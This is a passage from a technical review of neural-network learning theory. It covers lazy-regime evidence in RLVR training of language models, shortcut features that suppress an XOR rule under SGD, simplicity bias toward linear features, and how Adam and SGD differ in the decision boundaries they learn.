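The case for a kernel account may be strongest for some reinforcement learning of language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers problems such as mathematics questions, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that RLVR takes place in the lazy regime.

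They compared publicly released models with linear approximations around the models from which their training began, using the actual change in weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each model's predicted probabilities and its approximation's, which is zero when they agree, was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four RLVR models. It was 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers. The RLVR models' internal features also rotated less. In a separate test with a three-billion-parameter model, the kernel changed much less under RLVR than under supervised fine-tuning.

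The low divergences would be more convincing if the comparison included a baseline that assumes no change in the model's predictions. If RLVR barely changes those predictions, this baseline will also have a low divergence, although the kernel measurements provide separate support. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in their training data and in how far their weights moved. The number of changed weights doesn't seem to fully explain the differences in divergence. One supervised model left 69.5% of its weights unchanged, a larger share than two of the RLVR models did, yet its divergence was 17.9.

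*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that individual weights change nearly linearly during training. Even for weights that changed by more than 5%, a straight line explained over 70% of the variation on average. Weights can change linearly over time outside the lazy regime, which requires the network's output to be nearly linear in its weights.

If the hypothesis is right, the kernel at the start of RLVR should help predict which problems a model learns easily. Nguyen and colleagues measure the match between a kernel matrix $K$ and a vector of target labels $y$ by

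$$\frac{y^\top Ky}{\|K\|_F\,\|y\|^2},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, they pre-trained networks on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. Stronger imbalance reduced the match for the rare digits, and reinforcement learning then took longer to learn them. With language models, training improved easy mathematics problems much more than hard ones.

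Longer training may take a model out of the lazy regime. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. The model solved more of the problems that the original model had never solved, but it got worse at easy ones. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise. None of these comparisons tests whether the linear approximation also predicts a fine-tuned model's errors on shifted data, as a kernel theory of OOD generalization would require.

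## A linear shortcut beside an XOR rule

Fine-tuning starts from features learned in earlier training, but a network with random initial weights has to learn its own. It can therefore learn a shortcut that needs no new features before a core rule that does. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed such a case in a two-layer ReLU network. Earlier analyses of shortcuts often linearized the network or trained its layers one after the other, but theirs follows ordinary minibatch SGD on both layers together.

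### A task that only XOR solves

Each input has $d$ bits, each 1 or $-1$. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, $y=-x_1x_2$, which is 1 when the bits differ and $-1$ when they match. The third bit, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, which form the minority group. The remaining bits are random noise.

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each agree with the label exactly half the time, so a linear classifier gains nothing from either, but it can use $x_3$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut rule "predict $x_3$" is correct on 90% of training examples, while the XOR rule is always correct. The shortcut's accuracy falls to 50% if $x_3$ is independent of the label at test time, and to 10% if the correlation reverses with equal strength.

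Since every combination of bits can occur in training, only the XOR rule labels all the training inputs correctly. An analysis that looked only at which classifiers have the lowest training error, and ignored how the network is optimized, would therefore predict that the network learns XOR. SGD draws a fresh batch at every step, so the network can't memorize the exceptions to the shortcut the way it can on Waterbirds. If it relies on the shortcut, it gets minority examples wrong in training too.

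### Four parts of a neuron's weights

The network has $p$ hidden units and no bias terms:

$$f(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p a_j\max(0,\langle w_j,x\rangle).$$

Each hidden weight vector $w_j$ starts in a random direction with a small length $\theta$, and each output weight $a_j$ starts at $\theta$ or $-\theta$. Training minimizes the logistic loss.

The first two bits are $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ when the label is $1$, and $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ when it is $-1$. A neuron with a positive output weight should therefore respond to the direction $(1,-1)$, and one with a negative output weight to $(1,1)$. LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's weights based on these directions.

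| Component | If the output weight is positive | If the output weight is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Along $(1,-1)$ in the first two inputs | Along $(1,1)$ in the first two inputs |
| Opposing | Along $(1,1)$ in the first two inputs | Along $(1,-1)$ in the first two inputs |
| Spurious | On the third input | On the third input |
| Orthogonal | On the noise inputs | On the noise inputs |

For example, if a neuron has a positive output weight and weights of 0.3 and $-0.5$ on the first two inputs, its signal component is $(0.4,-0.4)$ and its opposing component is $(-0.1,-0.1)$. Four neurons with only signal components, one for each combination of the first two bits, can compute XOR exactly.

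### Why the shortcut grows first

At the start, the network's output is close to zero, so all examples have gradients of nearly the same size. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. Leaving out small terms, a neuron's output weight $a$ and its shortcut weight $w_3$ follow

$$\frac{da}{d\tau}\approx\left(\tfrac12-\lambda\right)w_3,\qquad \frac{dw_3}{d\tau}\approx\left(\tfrac12-\lambda\right)a .$$

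The neuron fires on about half of the examples. Of those, a share $1-\lambda$ are majority examples, which push $w_3$ towards the sign of $a$, and a share $\lambda$ are minority examples, which push it the other way. Averaged over all examples, the net push towards the sign of $a$ is therefore about $\frac12\big((1-\lambda)-\lambda\big)=\frac12-\lambda$.

If $w_3$ starts with the opposite sign to $a$, it soon changes sign, because $a$ is usually much larger. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $w_3=-0.1a$ at the start, the change takes about 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this short period of sign alignment Phase Ia. In Phase Ib, $w_3$ and $a$ reinforce each other and grow exponentially.

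The gradient on the signal component is weaker. In a neuron with a positive output weight, examples that begin with $(1,-1)$ move the weights towards that direction, and examples that begin with $(-1,1)$ move them the opposite way. These updates cancel unless the neuron fires more often on one kind of example. The random initial weights create a slight imbalance of this kind, which training amplifies.

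For $d=100$, a typical signal component starts at a tenth of the weight vector's length. By the same approximation, it grows at a rate of about $0.04\,\theta$, compared with $0.4\,\theta$ for the shortcut weight when $\lambda=0.1$. The ratio of the shortcut's rate to the signal's grows like $\sqrt d$. Nothing suppresses the signal yet, but it grows much more slowly than the shortcut.

### How the shortcut suppresses the signal

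In Phase II, the shortcut determines nearly every prediction. Majority examples have a margin of about $\bar\gamma$ and minority examples a margin of about $-\bar\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ is half the average squared shortcut weight. The shortcut weights now grow at a rate proportional to

$$w_3\left(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\right),\qquad \psi(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}} .$$

Growth slows as $\bar\gamma$ rises because majority examples with large margins have small gradients, as in gradient starvation. Those small gradients also slow the growth of the signal component, since most examples belong to the majority.

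The shortcut also starts to determine when a neuron fires. Once $w_3$ outweighs the noise, a neuron with a positive output weight fires on nearly all examples with $x_3=1$ and hardly any with $x_3=-1$, whatever the first two bits are. It then fires about equally often on $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so the imbalance that made the signal grow disappears. Minority examples still have large gradients because the network gets them wrong, but if $\lambda$ is small enough, there are too few of them to change the outcome.

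### What the theorem establishes

Theorem 3.2 of LaBonte and Muthukumar states that, for a large enough constant $C$, there is a training time $T$ at which the network satisfies

$$\text{majority accuracy}\ge1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{minority accuracy}\le d^{-C},$$

with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$. If the initial scale $\theta$ shrinks like a power of $1/d$, $T$ is of order $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. If $\theta$ shrinks only like a power of $1/\log d$, the time is shorter by a factor of $\log\log d$, and a batch size of $d$ times a power of $\log d$ is enough. The total number of examples is then about what SGD would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

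The theorem assumes a learning rate far below $1/\log^3d$, a width far above $\log^5d$ and a batch size far above $d\log^6(d)/\theta^2$. It also requires the minority's share, $\lambda$, to be far below $1/\log d$, and this condition most limits where the result applies. The share must shrink to zero as the dimension grows. With a million input dimensions, $1/\log d$ is about 0.07, and the 5% minority in Waterbirds is not far below that.

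Only the Phase II analysis needs this condition. The Phase I results also hold when $\lambda$ is a constant below one half. The theorem doesn't cover training past $T$, and its proof is specific to two-layer networks, Boolean inputs and a single shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, using $\lambda=0.1$, a learning rate of 0.05, an initial scale of 0.01 and batches of 5,000. The shortcut weights grew exponentially and then more slowly, while the signal components remained small. Since $\log^5 100$ is about 2,000, a width of 10 is far below what the theorem requires. The simulation suggests that a network can come to rely on the shortcut under much weaker conditions than the proof assumes.

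### What a kernel learns from the same examples

Without the shortcut, SGD learns XOR from far fewer examples than the NTK needs. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that a two-layer ReLU network trained by minibatch SGD needs about $d$ examples, times a power of $\log d$. The NTK needs on the order of $d^2$. Any algorithm that treats all rotations of the inputs alike needs at least about $d$, so SGD is close to the best possible for such algorithms.

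*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) also compares the number of training steps, which is about $d^2$ in the kernel regime and a power of $\log d$ in Glasgow's result. The paper proves that a fixed-width network with quadratic activations, trained with very large step sizes, learns XOR in about $\log d$ steps, again from about $d$ examples.

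The kernel is slower because it fixes the strength of every feature in advance. If it treats all directions alike, it gives the same strength to all $d(d-1)/2$ products of two bits, and $x_1x_2$ is only one of 4,950 such products when $d=100$. In the network, neurons that happen to align slightly with a signal direction grow exponentially, so an alignment of order $1/\sqrt d$ becomes large in time of order $\log d$. Each batch needs about $d$ examples because random variation between batches would otherwise hide such a small alignment.

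A kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs, and so treats all directions alike, can learn only the linear component of the target from on the order of $d$ examples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this result and its cause. Independent inputs are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so their inner product divided by $d$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, and the kernel is almost linear for such small values. Its non-linear part helps fit the training examples but has hardly any effect at a typical test point.

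In the task with the shortcut, the linear component of the label is $(1-2\lambda)x_3$, so a kernel trained on a large enough multiple of $d$ examples should also follow the shortcut. It makes the same mistakes as the network in Theorem 3.2, but it makes them because it has too few examples to find a product of two bits. SGD could find the product from about as many examples if the shortcut did not suppress it.

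Balancing the groups, so that $\lambda=\frac12$, would distinguish the two causes. The network could then learn XOR from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, while the kernel would do no better than guessing.

With many more than $d^2$ examples, by contrast, a kernel can learn XOR even if the shortcut is present, because XOR is the only rule that fits all of them. In the simulation with 100 inputs, 500 steps would use 2.5 million examples, far more than $d^2 = 10{,}000$. Kernel theory allows kernel regression to learn XOR with that much data, so the simulation doesn't test the claim about sample size, though it does show how a shortcut delays feature learning.

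### Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations

XOR is much more complex than a single bit. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset in which they could adjust the difference in complexity. The label is a function of some bits, the shortcut is a function of others, and the rest are noise. In the experiments, both functions were either parities, which multiply all their bits together, or staircases. A staircase of degree 3 outputs the sign of $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, so a network can learn it one term at a time.

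Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units on fresh batches. Simpler shortcuts delayed the learning of the core rule more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core rule caused some delay. Strengthening the shortcut's correlation with the label had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core rule perfectly. The delay depends partly on the optimizer, since *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained on this dataset with Adam used the core rule more than those trained with SGD.

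For parities, Qiu and colleagues calculated how strongly the first gradient favours the shortcut. If the shortcut has degree $s$, the core rule has degree $c$ and there are $n$ bits in all, the ratio of the shortcut's gradient to the core rule's is roughly

$$(1-2\lambda)\,n^{(c-s)/2},$$

apart from constants. (They use $\lambda$ for the majority's share; here it remains the minority's.) The formal result covers even degrees, but inserting $s=1$ and $c=2$ gives the same $\sqrt n$ head start as in the XOR task.

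Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition of similar form in the NTK regime. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The shortcut grows faster at first if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c .$$

The factor $2\alpha-1$, which equals $1-2\lambda$, again appears because the majority and minority have opposite effects. The shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when the majority is 95%, as in Waterbirds, but 5 times as strong when the majority is 60%.

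Under this condition, Fazla and Hashemi proved that, for a period early in training, the expected margin is positive for majority examples and negative for minority examples. The result applies only to the start of training and to features of fixed strength, so it cannot show how long the shortcut's advantage lasts in a network that learns features, where the core feature can grow stronger.

### Learning XOR while keeping the shortcut

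The shortcut's advantage may be temporary if $\lambda$ is constant. Suppose the network has learned the best predictor that uses only the shortcut. With $\lambda=0.1$, it gives majority examples a margin of $\log 9$, or 2.2, and minority examples a margin of $-2.2$. Logistic loss then scales the gradients of majority examples by 0.1 and those of minority examples by 0.9. Averaged over all examples, the factor is

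$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18,$$

compared with 0.5 for a network whose output is zero. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient for the core rule shrinks in the same proportion, to 36% of its value without the shortcut. In general, the proportion is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the minority, however small it is, and the total reaches zero only if there is no minority at all.

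LaBonte and Muthukumar saw late learning in simulations with larger values of $\lambda$. The shortcut weights grew past their equilibrium and then shrank, and several neurons developed large signal components around step 500. For sufficiently large $\lambda$, the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly.

They also estimated when the signal overtakes the shortcut in a simplified model of a single neuron. If the shortcut is at its equilibrium and the signal component starts at length $r$, the estimate is

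$$\tau^*=\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/r)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The table applies this formula with $r=0.001$, a typical starting value for the simulated networks, and a learning rate of 0.05.

| Minority share $\lambda$ | Equilibrium margin $\gamma^*$ | Gradient for the core rule, compared with no shortcut | Steps until the signal overtakes the shortcut |
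|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 64% | about 320 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 36% | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 4% | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.4% | about 11,400 |

In this model, the minority's share affects when the network learns XOR but not whether it does. This is consistent with the results of Qiu and colleagues, whose networks learned the core rule despite 99% agreement. Theorem 3.2 describes a training time too short for the network to learn the core rule.

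The estimated times are uncertain, though. The model assumes the signal grows as fast as its upper bound allows, so real networks may take longer. It also puts the signal and the shortcut in the same neuron, but in the simulations the signal grew in neurons with small shortcut weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full proof for constant $\lambda$ open.

Qiu and colleagues also found this division into separate groups of neurons. They showed that when a neuron's shortcut weights are large enough to determine whether it fires, its gradient on the core inputs is zero. These neurons continue to encode only the shortcut and use up part of the network's capacity, so a small network may never learn the core rule.

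Learning the core rule doesn't erase the shortcut. Let $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ be the contributions of the core rule and the shortcut to a majority example's margin. A minority example then has margin $\gamma_c-\gamma_s$, and the expected loss, up to a constant factor, is

$$(1-\lambda)\log\left(1+e^{-\gamma_c-\gamma_s}\right)+\lambda\log\left(1+e^{-\gamma_c+\gamma_s}\right).$$

For $\lambda=0.1$, the value of $\gamma_s$ that minimizes Qiu and colleagues' loss is 2.2 when $\gamma_c=0$ and about 1.2 when $\gamma_c=3$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, this value approaches $\frac12\log9$, or about 1.1. It is positive at every finite core margin, so longer training alone would not remove the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues say instead that it goes to zero, and they attribute the shortcut's persistence to the limited length of training.

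A remaining contribution of 1.1 is harmless once $\gamma_c$ exceeds it, unless the shortcut takes larger values at test time. In the experiments, strongly correlated shortcuts remained in the network even with regularization, while a shortcut that agreed with the label only 60% of the time gradually faded.

### Retraining the last layer

The separation between core and shortcut neurons helps explain why last-layer retraining can work. This method, also called Deep Feature Reweighting, trains the whole network on the biased data. It then freezes the hidden layers and fits a new output layer, usually with strong regularization, to data in which all groups are the same size. If separate neurons carry the two features, the new output layer can give less weight to the shortcut neurons without losing the core rule.

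Qiu and colleagues found that retraining sharply reduced the output weights of shortcut neurons relative to those of core neurons. It helped most early in training, when the network had begun to learn the core rule but still relied on the shortcut for its predictions. A small amount of balanced data provided most of the benefit, and even retraining on the original biased data with a heavy L1 penalty made the network more robust.

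To look for the same separation in image networks, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut. Few neurons had large weights in both cases, so the features appear to be largely separate at that layer.

Last-layer retraining needs hidden units that already contain the core rule. At the end of the period Theorem 3.2 describes, the signal components have grown little beyond their small initial values, so a new output layer would have little to use. In principle, a very wide network might still recover XOR from the random parts of its hidden weights, but it would then work like a fixed-feature model and need far more examples. At constant $\lambda$, training the original network for longer before retraining the last layer could solve this.

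### When early mistakes identify the minority

Just Train Twice, a method for data without group labels, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core rule, so that its mistakes are mostly minority examples.

The XOR analysis supports this assumption for a simple shortcut, but it also shows that the mistakes need not match the minority before the end of Phase I. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network should therefore train at least until Phase I ends. If $\lambda$ is constant, there is also an upper limit on training time, because a network that has learned XOR no longer makes mistakes on the minority in particular.

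With other shortcuts, there may be no suitable time to stop. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the selected examples and the true minority as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. The method identified the minority when the shortcut was a simple parity and the target was a much more complex one. With staircases, the network learned parts of both functions at the same time. The overlap stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point, and giving the selected examples extra weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The method failed similarly on an image dataset with a harder shortcut.

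Qiu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks make such methods look more reliable than they are, because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. Fazla and Hashemi's measurements on Waterbirds fit this criticism. During training, they took images of landbirds on land and gave a ResNet-50 the bird and the background separately. The network's scores for the background settled much faster than its scores for the bird.

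If the right examples are selected, giving them extra weight raises the effective value of $\lambda$. With a minority of 10%, a weight of 9 on each minority example gives the two groups equal total weight and reduces the shortcut's initial growth factor, $\frac12-\lambda$, from 0.4 to zero. The weights can matter here, unlike in the lazy models that Zhai and colleagues studied, because they affect which features grow.

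## One easy feature among several harder ones

In the XOR task, the shortcut was wrong on some training examples, and those errors eventually led the network to learn the core rule. The problem is harder when every feature predicts every training label correctly, but one feature separates the classes with a straight boundary while the others need a bent one. A network can reach zero training error with any of them, so fitting the labels does not require learning a harder feature.

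### Networks that ignore the harder features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets from features whose simplicity they could measure. Their linear feature takes values between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating, well-separated intervals. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to use it optimally, which is one for the linear feature and four for a feature with five slabs.

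One synthetic dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Shah and colleagues tested which of these a trained network uses by replacing a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, which breaks the feature's link to the label. They then measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 when the network ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 when the ranking is random. Randomizing the linear feature lowered the AUC from 1 to 0.5. Randomizing all the slab features at once left the AUC at 1 and hardly changed the network's outputs.

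Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear feature, even with 249 slab features beside it. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the slabs. The same thing happened when the easy feature was nonlinear. Given one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features, the networks relied on the five-slab feature alone.

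In an image test, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy by using the digit and ignoring the vehicle. The vehicle is a slightly weaker clue in practice, since a network trained only to tell the vehicles apart reached 95.4%.

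The networks relied on a linear feature even when it was less accurate than the slabs. Shah and colleagues made 10% of the linear feature's values uninformative, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and combined it with seven-slab features that predicted all of them. Even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, the networks' test accuracy was about 95%, and randomizing the linear feature reduced it to 50%.

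The networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% training accuracy, so they had fitted most of the examples that the linear feature cannot label. They had apparently memorized those examples instead of learning the slabs. Memorization may explain why they differed from Qiu and colleagues' networks, which trained on fresh examples and eventually learned the core rule.

### A proof for wide networks that learn features

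Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn to depend only on the one feature that separates the classes linearly. Their data have $d$ features, independent of one another within each class. The first is at least $\gamma$ for positive examples and at most $-\gamma$ for negative ones. Every other feature takes values that include 1 and −1 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class, so none of them separates the classes linearly. A nonlinear rule on at least one of these harder features still separates the classes perfectly.

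The theorem covers infinitely wide networks in the rich regime. If $\gamma\ge1$, training ends with two kinds of hidden unit, one with input weights along $x_1$ and the other along $-x_1$. The weights on all other features are zero, however many features there are.

The proof uses Chizat and Bach's result that such networks approach a maximum margin over neurons, so it depends on their convergence assumptions. A rough calculation shows why maximizing this margin favors the linear feature. With biases ignored and $\gamma=1$, a unit with weight 1 on $x_1$ outputs 1 on every positive example at the margin. A unit with weight 1 on $x_2$ outputs 1 only when $x_2=1$, so the network also needs a unit for $x_2=-1$, and the two units' outputs average ½. Spreading the weight over many harder features doesn't raise this average, because each example still activates only about half of the units.

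The condition $\gamma\ge1$ matters because a harder feature can give a larger margin than the linear one when $\gamma$ is small. Suppose the total weight of a network's units, including the biases, is 1. For $\gamma\ge1$, the best network that uses only the linear feature then has a normalized margin of $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}/2$, which is 0.71 at $\gamma=1$. If the harder features take only the values 1, −1 and 0, a network that uses just one of them can reach a margin of 0.2. For $\gamma=0.1$, the linear feature alone gives only about 0.1, so the maximum-margin network cannot rely on it alone.

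Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem that they say holds even when the linear feature has a much smaller margin than the slab feature. This is compatible with the result of Morwani and colleagues, because the theorem describes a network after brief training with hinge loss, whereas Morwani and colleagues describe the limit of training with logistic loss. A weak linear feature can therefore dominate a network whose training stopped early, or whose hinge loss has reached zero, even if relying on that feature does not maximize the margin.

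### Swapping parts of two images

To look for the same dependence in real data, Morwani and colleagues passed images through a frozen ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units on the resulting 2,048 features. Besides the digit-and-vehicle images, they used Waterbirds and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which they also reduced to two classes.

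Let $P$ be the projection onto the few directions that the small network appears to use, and $P_\perp$ the projection onto all the others. The test combines two images $x$ and $x'$ into

$$\tilde x=Px+P_\perp x'.$$

If the network depends only on the directions in $P$, it should classify $\tilde x$ as it classified $x$. The last two columns give the percentage of combined inputs for which the prediction matched the label of $x$ and the label of $x'$, respectively.

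| Data and regime | Directions in $P$ | Ordinary accuracy | Matches label of $x$ | Matches label of $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette, rich | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Two-class Imagenette, lazy | 1 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Imagenette, rich | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Imagenette, lazy | 15 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Waterbirds, rich | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds, lazy | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 62.4% |
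| Digits and vehicles, rich | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |
| Digits and vehicles, lazy | 2 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 49.8% |

The 62% on Waterbirds doesn't mean the other directions matter. Only about 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so predictions with the same class proportions would match an unrelated label about 65% of the time by chance.

In the rich regime, one to ten of the 2,048 directions determine most predictions. The other directions still affect the exact outputs, which changed by 25% to 39% of their size when Morwani and colleagues replaced those directions. They also contain useful information, since a new network trained on them alone classified the images with high accuracy.

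The rich networks used about as many directions as a linear classifier would, which is what the theorem suggests. A linear classifier uses exactly one direction for two classes and at most ten for ten classes, which makes the small number of directions less remarkable. The test doesn't show whether the directions used on Waterbirds represent the bird, the scene, or both, so it doesn't directly measure robustness to a new background.

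Morwani and colleagues used the test to build a more varied pair of networks. They trained a second network after removing the directions that the first one relied on, then averaged the two networks' outputs. This pair was much more robust to random noise in the features than a pair of independently trained networks, but its two networks still shared most of their mistakes. On Waterbirds, 14.5% of mistakes did not overlap, compared with 2.9% for independent training.

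### Simplicity bias in the lazy regime

The table shows that lazy networks can also depend on few directions, so simplicity bias does not require feature learning. Morwani and colleagues proved this for a narrower dataset in which $x_1$ equals $\gamma$ times the label and every other feature is 1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. When $d$ is very large and $\gamma$ is at least 7 but small compared with $\sqrt d$, swapping the harder features of any two examples doesn't change the labels that the NTK's maximum-margin classifier predicts.

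A classifier that combined all the harder features could have a margin of order $\sqrt d$ on these data. The kernel classifier instead relies on one feature with a much smaller margin, so a comparatively small change to $x_1$ can reverse its prediction.

This theorem covers only the predicted label, whereas in the rich regime the output itself doesn't depend on the harder features. The weights also differ. In the rich regime, the first-layer weight matrix responded to only a few directions near the end of training, and Morwani and colleagues could read $P$ from its top singular vectors. In the lazy regime, the matrix still responded to many directions, so they had to search for a projection that preserved the correct predictions while making the remaining directions uninformative. Someone who inspected only the weights of a lazy network could therefore miss its simplicity bias.

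### An early phase in which networks are nearly linear

The first steps of training help explain why both kinds of network favour the linear feature. When a ReLU network's output is close to zero, a hidden unit with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$ receives an average update proportional to

$$a\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{\langle w,x\rangle>0\}\,y\,x\big]=\frac a2\,\mathbb E[yx]+\frac a2\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{sign}(\langle w,x\rangle)\,y\,x\big].$$

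The vector $v=\mathbb E[yx]$ measures the linear correlation of each input with the label, and it is the same for every unit. Units with positive output weights move along $v$ and the others along $-v$. If the initial weights are small, the combined output is soon close to a multiple of

$$\max(0,\langle v,x\rangle)-\max(0,-\langle v,x\rangle)=\langle v,x\rangle,$$

which is a linear function, even though every unit is non-linear.

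Suppose that $x_1=y$, that $x_2$ is 1 or −1 in one class and 0 in the other, and that the remaining inputs are noise. The linear correlation with $y$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The network can learn about $x_2$ only through the last term of the update, which depends on how strongly the unit's random weights respond to $x_2$. With 100 inputs, a typical unit receives an update of 0.5 on $x_1$ and about 0.02 on $x_2$, leaving out the factor $a$. The ratio of the two updates grows like $\sqrt d$, as it did for the shortcut in the XOR task. In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, the final weights on the two features also differ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

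Kalimeris, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found a similar phase in experiments on ordinary training. As *The Rich and the Simple* summarizes their results, networks trained with SGD first make predictions that correlate highly with those of the best linear predictor, and later improve by using more complex features. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that, for certain input distributions, a linear model can reproduce the early training of a two-layer network. Linear theory can therefore be accurate early in training even if the network later learns features.

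How long this phase matters depends on the errors the linear function leaves. If it misclassifies many examples, they continue to produce large gradients, from which the network can learn non-linear features, but if it classifies every example correctly by a wide margin, little or no gradient remains. The results of Shah and colleagues are therefore compatible with a tendency to learn complex features later, because the networks had no remaining errors on their noiseless data.

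### Three clusters and a different optimizer

These results describe gradient descent or SGD, but engineers often use Adam, an optimizer that divides the averaged gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's size. *The Rich and the Simple* shows that this can change which boundary a network learns. Its theory covers a two-layer ReLU network without biases, trained on data from three Gaussian clusters, two labeled 1 and one labeled −1.

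For example, let the positive clusters have centres $\mu_+=(0.225,\,0.3)$ and $\mu_-=(0.225,\,-0.3)$, the negative cluster have centre $\mu_0=(-0.375,\,0)$, and every cluster have standard deviation $\sigma=0.25$. The sign of $x_1$ is a good classifier but not the best one, because points with large $|x_2|$ are more likely to belong to the positive class. The best boundary therefore bends left above and below the origin.

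With infinite data and the loss $-y\,f(x)$, gradient descent moves a unit with output weight $a$ in the direction

$$\frac a4\left[p_+\mu_++p_-\mu_--2p_0\mu_0+\sigma(q_++q_--2q_0)\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right].$$

Here $p_+$, $p_-$ and $p_0$ are the fractions of each cluster on which the unit fires. $q_+$, $q_-$ and $q_0$ are the standard normal density evaluated at each cluster centre's position relative to the unit's firing threshold.

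A unit with $a=1$ whose weights point 20 degrees above the $x_1$ axis fires on 90% of the upper positive cluster, 67% of the lower one and 8% of the negative cluster. The contributions of the positive clusters add up in the first coordinate but mostly cancel in the second, so the update is about $(0.117,\,0.022)$. This update points only 11 degrees above the axis, so it turns the unit towards the axis. Over time, every unit lines up with the $x_1$ axis, and the boundary becomes the straight line $x_1=0$.

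Without its running averages, Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The update $(0.117,\,0.022)$ becomes $(1,\,1)$ times the learning rate, which turns the unit away from the axis. Units with positive output weights end up pointing along $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, depending on where they started. For units with negative output weights, the second component of the update changes sign at every step, so these units settle along $(-1,0)$. The resulting boundary is

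$$3x_1+|x_2|=0,$$

while the best boundary is close to $2x_1+|x_2|=0$ when $x_2$ is large. At the point $(-0.1,\,0.5)$, the straight boundary predicts −1, but both the bent boundary and the best classifier predict 1.

These theorems assume infinite data, two input dimensions, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. Because the loss $-y\,f(x)$ never levels off, every example keeps the same influence no matter how well the network classifies it, so gradient starvation can't explain the difference between the optimizers here. The theorem for sign updates also requires small initial weights and moderate noise, with the height of the positive centres (0.3 in the example) between 0.8 and 1.5 times $\sigma$.

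In simulations that used finite data, the usual logistic loss and Adam's running averages, Adam still learned a bent boundary, while gradient descent learned a nearly straight one. Their test accuracies differed by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Training with batches of 50 examples made Adam's boundary less bent.

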